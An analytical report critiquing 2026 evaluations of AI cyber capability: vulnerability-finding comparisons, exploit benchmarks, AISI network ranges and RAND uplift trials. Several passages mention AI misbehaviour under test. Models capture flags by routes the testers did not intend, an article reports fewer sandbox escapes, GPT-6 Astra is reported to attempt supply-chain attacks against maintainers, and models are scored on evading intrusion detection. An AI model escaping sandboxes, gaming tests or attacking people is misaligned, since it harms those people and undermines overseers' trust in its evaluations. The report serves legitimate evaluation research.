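To compare two models, we would give them the same code and the same budget rather than the same number of runs, because one model may cost far more per run.

A fair comparison tests both models on the same code, before anyone fixes the flaws that either one finds. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and two equally good models each find 60% of the flaws in any code they test. The first model finds 60, and the developers fix them. The second then finds 24 of the remaining 40, so it looks less than half as good.

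False positives, which are reports of flaws that don't exist, add to the cost, as they do in a bug bounty. Suppose two models each find 50 real flaws for $10,000, but one produces 60 reports and the other 500. If checking a report costs $200, each real flaw costs $440 with the first model and $2,200 with the second.

In Anthropic's fairest published comparison, each model got one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at the next two, and ten at the top level, where an attacker controls what the program does.

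Each model was run the same number of times on the same code, but Mythos costs several times as much to use as Opus 4.6, according to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. For the same money, Opus could have made several attempts at each starting point and perhaps caused as many minor crashes as Mythos. Extra attempts seem less likely to have closed the gap at the top step, which neither older model reached. But reaching that step takes skill at building exploits as well as finding flaws.

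### The $50 flaw

The most famous result from April is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Carlini and colleagues made a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure is misleading because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The search produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, they cost about $500 each on average, which is a reasonable figure for a defender who wants to fix them all. An attacker who needs a flaw as serious as the famous one should expect to pay closer to $20,000.

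Even that estimate is shaky because it comes from a single success. If every run had the same independent chance of finding such a flaw, one success in a thousand runs would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average of 0.03 to 5.6 successes per thousand. The expected cost per success could then be anywhere from about $3,600 to $790,000. These figures exclude the wages of the people who built the system and checked its output.

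At the salary in Google's study of historical attacks, $20,000 would pay for about two weeks of an expert's time. Nobody has published how long a person would need to find this flaw, so we can't calculate the saving. But few experts could promise to find a serious flaw in OpenBSD in two weeks, so AI probably did make the search cheaper.

The flaw's age is weak evidence that people couldn't have found it. RAND's data suggest a 5.7% chance per year that someone else will find a given flaw. At that rate, about one flaw in five would go unnoticed for 27 years.

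A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, is somewhat better evidence. FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Researchers have spent years running fuzzers on it, which feed a program huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes. Carlini and colleagues say that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed this flaw. Mythos Preview found it and several others in a search costing about $10,000. So AI does find flaws that earlier methods missed, though an expert told to study that part of the code might have found this one too. Carlini and colleagues also doubted that anyone could turn it into a working exploit, so a flaw can be old and well hidden without being very dangerous.

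### How many of the thousands are serious?

Carlini and colleagues also reported thousands of other flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Human experts had checked 198 of the model's reports by then. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports weaker results from a larger check. It is a May update on the company's scheme to let selected organisations search their own software with Mythos Preview before similar models become widely available. It also covers Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. These results are a better guide than the 89% because the sample is much larger. At the 62.4% rate, about 3,900 of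 the 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical would deserve that rating.

Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by then. Outsiders can't check that number, because companies often fix their own flaws quietly. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

For that part, Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard. These were its totals on 2 November:

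| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first number is the least useful because it includes every suspected flaw in a model's output before anyone checked it. The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that share includes flaws someone else had already reported and flaws maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). More than half of the findings reported to maintainers were sent without an outside review.

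VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had used only two of them. But attackers use few published flaws of any kind, and a CVE often appears long after someone finds the flaw. These counts are therefore a poor measure of how well the models find flaws.

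VulnCheck also points out that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic uses that label for a finding that matches another of its own, so the increase shows that it had been counting many flaws more than once. Duplicates now make up over a fifth of the 7,349 entries in its public ledger. VulnCheck seems to have misread the increase as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first.

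VulnCheck's best evidence concerns a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The curl project had published 34 reports from the service. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, while nine awaited a decision. The rejection rate was 76% among the reports curl had judged, compared with 6% among the findings that outside firms reviewed for the dashboard. Flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, but the gap is still a good reason to ask who checked the findings behind any success rate before accepting it.

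Companies have had mixed results too. Anthropic says that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* says that Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with several AI models, compared with its usual five to ten a month, but that about 30% of the reports were false. Early users consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

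### Better models or more searching?

The research group Epoch AI tried to measure Mythos's effect by counting the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May.

Given the timing, Glasswing very likely caused much of the increase. But it provided money as well as a model, including up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The full amount would pay for 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD one. If the 21 organisations searched four times as hard as before, they could have published 3.6 times as many flaws without a better model.

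The earlier model Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source software by February, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws for a given budget is uncertain. That advantage may lie mostly in producing fewer false positives and judging better which flaws matter. When Epoch AI wrote in June, the best models scored close to the maximum on every public test of finding flaws in source code.

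The Firefox comparison has the same problem. Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in Firefox 148 after a search with Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic presents this as a more than tenfold improvement over the older model. But Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase both to more capable models and to Mozilla's engineers becoming much better at directing them. After the first batch of reports in February, the engineers built their own search system, which found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws even with Opus 4.6.

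Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, but it generally doesn't build exploits to check these ratings.

### Has AI passed the best human researchers?

Mozilla is in a good position to judge, since it has studied the work of top security researchers for years. In *The zero-days are numbered*, its Firefox team calls Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the best of them. The team had found no kind of flaw that people could find and the model couldn't, and it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

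If Mozilla is right, the model had matched the best human researchers at finding individual flaws but hadn't surpassed them. Mozilla's judgement depends on hindsight, because a flaw can look findable once someone has explained it. It also doesn't settle whether people could have found so many so quickly. Firefox had 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. That is a large gain in speed, and probably a reduction in cost too. AI would have expanded what is possible only if no human team could have kept up.

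Stenberg, curl's creator, was less impressed. In May he received the results of a Mythos scan that someone else had run for him, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl's 176,000 lines of code. He writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that his team confirmed only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier AI tools.

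But those earlier tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, as well as a dozen or more CVEs. Mythos searched the code after those fixes, and Stenberg acknowledges that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find. To learn whether Mythos was better, someone would have to run all the tools on the same old version of curl with the same budget. The result is good evidence that other AI tools were already strong, but weak evidence about how much Mythos added.

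Stenberg agrees with Mozilla on the main point, as he had not seen any AI report a new kind of vulnerability. AI tools found more vulnerabilities of familiar kinds, and were much better at this than traditional tools.

### Can small models do the same?

Fort, the founder of AISLE, argues that finding flaws doesn't require a model like Mythos. He gave eight small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of these models costs $0.11 per million tokens, the chunks of text that AI companies charge for. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight explained it fully.

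The main weakness is that Fort's models didn't have to search for the vulnerable code. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of his results, compares their task to telling a needle from a single straw rather than finding it in a haystack. Fort acknowledges that he gave the models the right function, and often hints as well, so they would do worse with a whole program.

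In a follow-up test, Fort gave six models the fixed FreeBSD code three times each. They wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of 18 attempts. Recognising the original flaw every time is weaker evidence of a model's skill if the model also flags the corrected code.

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model flags that one and two-thirds of the others. The user gets one real flaw and 666 false alarms. This example exaggerates the problem, because most sound code looks less suspicious than newly repaired code. One of the six models also got every attempt right.

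Fort replies that a good system around the model can narrow the search and filter out mistakes, so the system matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, but its results support his claim. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that AISLE searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished and found three more flaws, which FreeBSD's security team confirmed. This is much stronger evidence than the test on isolated code. It shows that Anthropic's search missed some flaws and that other systems can find real ones, but it doesn't show that a small model could have found everything Mythos did for the same money.

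### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber test avoids some of these problems. Irregular gives a model a goal, such as taking control of a particular piece of current software or hardware, without planting a flaw or suggesting a method. The model may need to find a new vulnerability or exploit a known one to reach the goal. Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

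| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. At the same price per token, Astra's successes would have cost much less than Sol's. This comparison is better evidence of a real improvement than a count of published flaws, because both models faced the same targets. But each challenge tests both finding flaws and building exploits, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from finding flaws.

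The zero at the Elite level doesn't establish that human experts are still ahead there, because the results include no success rates for human teams. The difficulty levels also don't match how hard the challenges were for the models, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular does report that Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target in these tests.

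Models have kept improving since then. Anthropic said Mythos 5.2, released in November, was better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026).

### Could attackers run out of zero-days?

A co-author of Epoch AI's analysis argues that AI will eventually favour defence if it can find nearly every flaw. Until now, there has been far more code than experts could read, so attackers and defenders have each found a small share of the flaws. They mostly found different ones, so attackers could keep using theirs. AI lets both sides search far more of the code. Once defenders have found and fixed almost all the flaws, attackers will have few zero-days left.

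A simple model shows what this argument needs. Suppose there are *N* flaws, attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders find and fix a share *d*. If the two searches are independent, attackers can still use *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws. Here are the results for 1,000 flaws when both sides do equally well:

| Share found by each side | Found by attackers | Still usable by attackers |
|---|---|---|
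| 2% | 20 | About 20 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 75% | 750 | About 190 |
| 90% | 900 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | About 10 |

When both sides get better at searching, attackers at first have more usable flaws. The number falls back to the original 20 only when both sides find 98% of the flaws. The Epoch AI co-author guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods have together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they searched. Even if that is right, an attacker with an equally good but independent search would still have many flaws to use.

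Defenders are better off if they and attackers find the same flaws, which is likely when both use the same model on the same code. VulnCheck provides some evidence of such overlap, describing an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it. But the three extra flaws in FreeBSD, and Vlcek's claim that different tools find very different sets of flaws, suggest that the overlap is far from complete. Defenders also benefit from searching first, which was the purpose of giving Glasswing's partners early access.

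Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them, because the model counts only fixed flaws. Anthropic's dashboard lists patches for 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers. If defenders found 90% of the 1,000 flaws but had fixed 12% of those, attackers who also found 90% could still use about 800. Many of the reports are recent, so the share patched should rise. But each published patch helps attackers exploit machines that haven't installed it, and some devices never receive updates.

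The main objection is that the supply of flaws isn't fixed. Stronger models may find deeper flaws that today's models miss, as Astra did where Sol had failed, so each new generation could give attackers new flaws to exploit. Mozilla disagrees, arguing that "the defects are finite" and that programs like Firefox have limited complexity because their designers divide them into parts people can understand. Mozilla also sees a risk that AI-written code will become too complicated for people to follow, which could create new flaws as fast as AI finds them.

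Researchers could test this by taking a program that an older model has searched thoroughly, fixing everything it found, and giving the older model and a new one equal budgets to search again. If only the new model found many serious flaws, the objection would look right. If neither found much, defenders would have reason to think the supply of flaws was running out. Curl is the closest to such a test so far. Mythos found little there after other AI tools had searched the code, but researchers were still sending Stenberg new reports while he was writing about it.

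## Judging tests in which AI builds exploits and breaks into networks

Finding a flaw is only the first step of an attack. Tests of the later steps, building an exploit and taking over a network, give clearer results than searches for new flaws, because testers can give every model the same target and check whether it gets in. AI improved greatly on these tests during 2026. But most of them compare models only with other models, so we can learn much less from them about how AI compares with the best human teams.

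### How testers check an exploit

A model that can crash a program often can't build an exploit for it, as Anthropic's N-day experiment showed. Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that many earlier tests counted a crash as success.

Many tests hide a secret string, called a flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. The model passes if it submits the right string. Grading a submitted string is much easier than grading a report of a new flaw, which an expert may have to check by hand.

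A model can still capture the flag in a way the testers didn't intend. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in the ExploitGym test, but got 69 of them without using the flaw the testers had given it. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the testers wanted to know whether models could exploit particular flaws, so the main score counts only the other 157.

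### The Firefox comparison

The most quoted result comes from Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues asked two models to build exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits. The 72.4% success rate that CSIS reports for Mythos probably comes from the same test, since 181 is 72.4% of 250.

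Many of the 181 exploits must have used the same flaws. The models worked on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found earlier, and Mozilla fixed only 22 after that search.

At these rates, Opus 4.6 needed at least a hundred attempts per exploit and Mythos Preview needed fewer than two. Someone with enough money could therefore have got an exploit from Opus 4.6 by trying repeatedly, at least for the easiest flaws. For those flaws, Mythos Preview made exploits cheaper and more dependable. People had also been building Firefox exploits long before AI could, so the jump from 2 to 181 isn't evidence that AI expands which attacks are possible.

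### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Two academic tests from spring 2026 cover more targets. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley test models on 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets the patch, as in Anthropic's N-day study, along with the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw. The test divides exploit building into 16 achievements, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. A program checks each achievement using values that change every time, so a model can't pass by guessing or copying an answer.

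ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. The two tests differ in ways that affect the scores:

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| The software's defences | On | Off in the main test |
| Limit per attempt | 300 turns | 2 hours |
| Check | Automatic | Flag, plus an AI judge |
| Full exploits by Opus 4.6 | 0 of 41 | 15 of 898 |
| Full exploits by Mythos Preview | 18 of 41 | 157 of 898 |

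A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley prefer to limit turns because a time limit penalises slow models. In ExploitGym, some models took about eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours. But the models' prices differ about tenfold, so two models with the same ExploitBench score may cost very different amounts. A limit on spending would reveal more about whether AI makes attacks cheaper.

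Lee and Brumley also object to switching off a program's defences, since getting past them is a large part of the work. On ExploitBench, the eight public models routinely reached the flawed code and made V8 crash. Among them, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got past the barrier that confines an attacker to a small part of the browser's memory, and it did so for only one flaw. Cheng and colleagues compare a full exploit in this test to taking over one browser tab, so even Mythos's 18 successes were far from giving it control of the computer.

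The low ExploitGym scores make the models look weaker than they are. The test's designers told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit at all, even with defences off. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview, which exploited 17% of all the flaws, exploited 27% of those it could have.

Human experts can do this kind of work too. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench, so it evidently thinks people can build them.

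One of Mythos Preview's exploits may have gone a little further. Public exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, whereas Mythos's worked almost every time. Lee and the original exploit's author had once discussed the same plan but dismissed it as too complex, according to Cheng and colleagues. They decided not to try it, so we don't know whether they would have failed. People had already exploited the flaw, so Mythos made a known attack more reliable.

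A third test, SCONE-bench, uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Thieves have already robbed these contracts, so we know humans can exploit them. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts in the test's latest version, taking $35 million in simulation.

The evidence for a speed effect is much better. Every success in ExploitGym took less than two hours, while RAND's median for a human expert was 22 days. The comparison favours AI because the defences were off and the model was given an input that triggered the flaw, but these advantages seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is more than 200-fold.

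Experts prepared the software and the instructions in all these tests. Cheng and colleagues expect exploit building to need "dramatically less specialist expertise" as such models spread, but no beginner took part.

### Epoch's index and the models released since

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them on exploit building, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in AI models since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

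Some people had thought the two models were about equally good because, according to Epoch AI, some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests. Newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a difference between them.

Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend, meaning it reached in April a level we would have expected around November. The trend covers only AI models, so we can't tell from this result whether Mythos is better or worse than human experts.

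Scores have continued to rise with later models. Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of whole attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench.

That 100% may not be comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41, because the security company MindFort describes Astra's test as covering 20 V8 flaws, not 41. Astra also scored only 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra may have learned from public write-ups of the older flaws, or fewer of the recent flaws may allow a full exploit. The 39% is probably the better guide to how well a model would attack new flaws.

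Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. If OpenAI used all 898 flaws and the usual settings, its score amounts to about two-thirds of the flaws that allow a full exploit.

### The Last Ones

An exploit gets an attacker into one program or machine. To test a whole intrusion, researchers build cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which an AI agent can attack one machine after another. The best-known ranges belong to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

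One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from studying the network to controlling all of it, and the designers deliberately left a route for the attacker to find. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

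*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that it was better at this task than the earlier version, because two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version never completed it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

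AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. At the $500,000 salary from Google's study, or about $250 an hour, that work would cost $5,000. The estimate does not come from a timed attempt, but the designers planned every step for a human attacker, so people could do it. No security staff were watching the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

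### Zero Energy

AISI's next big test, Zero Energy, was much harder. It represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network had automated protection against malicious software, and nobody had planted a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

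AISI published results for three OpenAI models on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%, which would still be high enough for almost any attacker.

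*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This is a better figure than the $50 for the OpenBSD flaw because there were no failed runs to pay for, but it is still the best of twelve. Someone who needed to break into the network within about five hours would have had to start many runs at once and pay for all of them. The fairer figures for a single attack are $168 and 15.4 hours.

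People took five months to build Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some reports, in suggesting that AI did the same work in five hours, compared the time to build the test with the time to pass it.

The conditions of the test affected the results in both directions:

| Condition | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Better than members of the public would get |
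| No person or AI was responding to intruders | Better |
| A setup error exposed internal systems | Better |
| Some Windows protections were off, and the latest patches were missing | Better |
| The models had no internet access | Worse |
| No person helped them | Worse |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since there was less to search but there were also fewer ways in |

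Turning off the safeguards was reasonable, because AISI wanted to measure what the models could do. The results apply to someone who has an unrestricted model or can get around the restrictions. OpenAI says that in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. Most people therefore couldn't easily repeat the experiment.

The setup error weakens the result more. It let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. According to Thesis9, AISI says the models effectively started with a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that AI can take over a well-defended network from the inside, but it doesn't show that AI can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

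The lack of active defenders matters because getting caught ends many real attacks. Irregular reports that in its tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network attacks but only 52% on evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion, so Astra was much better at breaking into networks but almost no better at hiding. However, Mandiant found that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed them. An agent that needs 15 hours might finish before being caught, even if it were much easier to detect than a human intruder.

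AI very likely does make this attack cheaper, even though the results include no human team for comparison. $168 buys about 40 minutes of the imagined expert's time. Probably no one could take over this network in that time, since AISI expected a person to need 20 hours for a much weaker one. AISI staff had to set up the agents, but gave them only a goal and no help as they worked.

The models probably also make attacks faster, though this is less certain. If The Last Ones takes a person 20 hours, Zero Energy should take longer, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 15.4 hours. But a large team could divide the work, and AISI's estimate could be wrong. The test also didn't measure how much the models would help a person, so it doesn't show how much skill an attacker would need.

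### From no successes to all of them

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. This was a new capability for OpenAI's models, but it could have come from small improvements at each step, which can greatly change the result when an attack has many steps.

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and one failure ends it. If the model completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability *p*³².

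| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model that completes 80% of the steps it tries has most of the necessary skills but will almost never finish a long attack, while one that completes 99.9% will nearly always finish. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the success rate rises less suddenly as models improve. A model may also lack one essential skill, and then every attempt will fail until a newer model has that skill. To tell whether Sol was unreliable or lacked a skill, we would need to know how far it got before it failed.

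The Last Ones shows the same pattern. Mythos Preview completed three attacks and Opus 4.6 completed none, but the difference looks much less like a sudden leap when we count steps, since Mythos completed 22 on average and Opus 16.

The tools around a model can also affect its score. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). But a cheap harness, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, then closed the gap. Thesis9 notes that Sol might also have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing or different instructions. A score of zero may therefore reflect the test conditions rather than a limit of the model.

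These results don't show how often people would succeed at the same tests. The best human team might solve Zero Energy every time, in which case GPT-6 Astra has only matched people. If that team solved it one time in ten, AI would be far more reliable, but the attack would still be one that people can carry out.

### What a human baseline would add

Some tests already have a human baseline. AISI adapted some of its early tasks from public hacking contests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that many people have attempted these tasks and the organisers recorded how long the first solution took, so AISI can compare AI with humans without collecting new data. However, contest tasks usually test one skill at a time, and nobody holds public contests on private networks that take five months to build, so tests on those networks lack this baseline.

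AISI could get a baseline for Zero Energy by inviting several expert teams to attack it without AI. The teams would need the same goal and starting access as the models, including the accidental foothold. AISI would have to record their working hours as well as the days that passed. SpecterOps couldn't take part, because its staff already know the network.

| Result for the human teams | What it would suggest about AI |
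|---|---|
| Several succeed within days | A large cost effect, and some speed effect |
| One succeeds after months | Large cost and speed effects, and possibly a ceiling effect where the attacker has a deadline |
| All fail after months of well-funded work | Some evidence of a ceiling effect |

A human team's failure would be the hardest result to interpret. If a team gave up after a week, that would show only that the task takes more than a week, and an intelligence service could spend a year on an important target. The teams would also have to be among the best in the world. Comparing AI with typical professionals would help to estimate how much it helps typical attackers, but it wouldn't show the limits of what people can do without AI.

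The expert review of Zero Energy's design is a weak substitute for a baseline. The models found ways through a network that the reviewers had tried to make secure, so the reviewers had missed something. But reviewers check a design for weaknesses, while attackers can spend weeks experimenting on the running system. People often break into networks that other experts have approved.

A human baseline would also help AISI judge later models. GPT-6.2 Astra already has a perfect score on Zero Energy, so a better model can improve only on its time and cost. Without a baseline, AISI can only report that one model is faster or cheaper than another. If it knew that the best human team needed, say, 300 hours of work, it could report each new model's time and cost as a fraction of the team's.

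## Measuring whether AI lowers the skill an attacker needs

Experts prepared all the tests described so far, so the results are weak evidence of what a beginner could do. To measure a skill-floor effect, researchers look for uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with AI than the same attacker would do without it. A person can't attempt the same target for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers compare two groups of people. In a randomised trial, they choose at random who gets the AI.

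### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to run such a trial with people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Both groups attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that makes up a complete attack.

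On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced differences that large.

Suppose half of the participants were novices, 40 with AI and 40 without, and AI raised their completion rate from 30% to 48%. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect would run from −3 to +39 percentage points, so AI might slightly lower the completion rate or more than double it. Even if the true effect were 18 points, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 220 novices in total.

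The result on the easiest chain therefore doesn't show that chatbots helped or that they were useless. The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is even weaker. In the same example, the 13-point difference in uplift between the two groups would have an interval from about −17 to +43 points.

The harder chains are more informative. If one of the 78 or so people with AI had finished a particular chain, the true completion rate for people like them would very likely be under 7%. So 2025 chatbots didn't enable many people to carry out these attacks within the eight hours allowed.

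Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, chatbots may have increased the number of people who try hacking more than the number who succeed.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences weren't significant either. These figures also exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower novices finish when they would otherwise have failed, their times would make AI look less useful than it was.

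### What refusals did to the result

Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. Refusals probably reduced the uplift, but we can't tell by how much. Excluding the people who were refused wouldn't tell us, because they may have asked blunter questions or got further into the attack than the others.

The trial is therefore better evidence of the help the public could get from ordinary chatbots in late 2025 than of the help a criminal could get from an unrestricted model.

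Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and found other reasons for caution. One interviewee, working on a cybersecurity study, had seen the same model start refusing more requests after an update. Another expected that people completely new to AI would gain little at first but might succeed after six months of practice. Participants in the group without AI may also break the rules and use it, which makes the uplift look smaller. The studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants, so RAND's trial was fairly large for its field.

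### The same challenges, with agents

RAND soon tried the challenges again with newer AI in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. At the $500,000 salary used earlier, $20 pays for about five minutes of an expert's time. The prompts required no meaningful knowledge of security, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

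These results are consistent with the trial. A chatbot can suggest a command, but its user has to run it, understand the output and describe what went wrong. An agent does all of that itself. The models were also newer, since Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, just after the trial ended. Because both changed at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting them act.

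The second study had no human participants. Novices in the trial provide a rough comparison, because they attempted the same challenges and mostly failed the harder ones. But nobody has shown that novices given the agent would match the researchers' results. Some might fail to install it or give up after a refusal. One agent benefited from progress a different model had already made on the same target, so at least one reported time or cost is probably too low.

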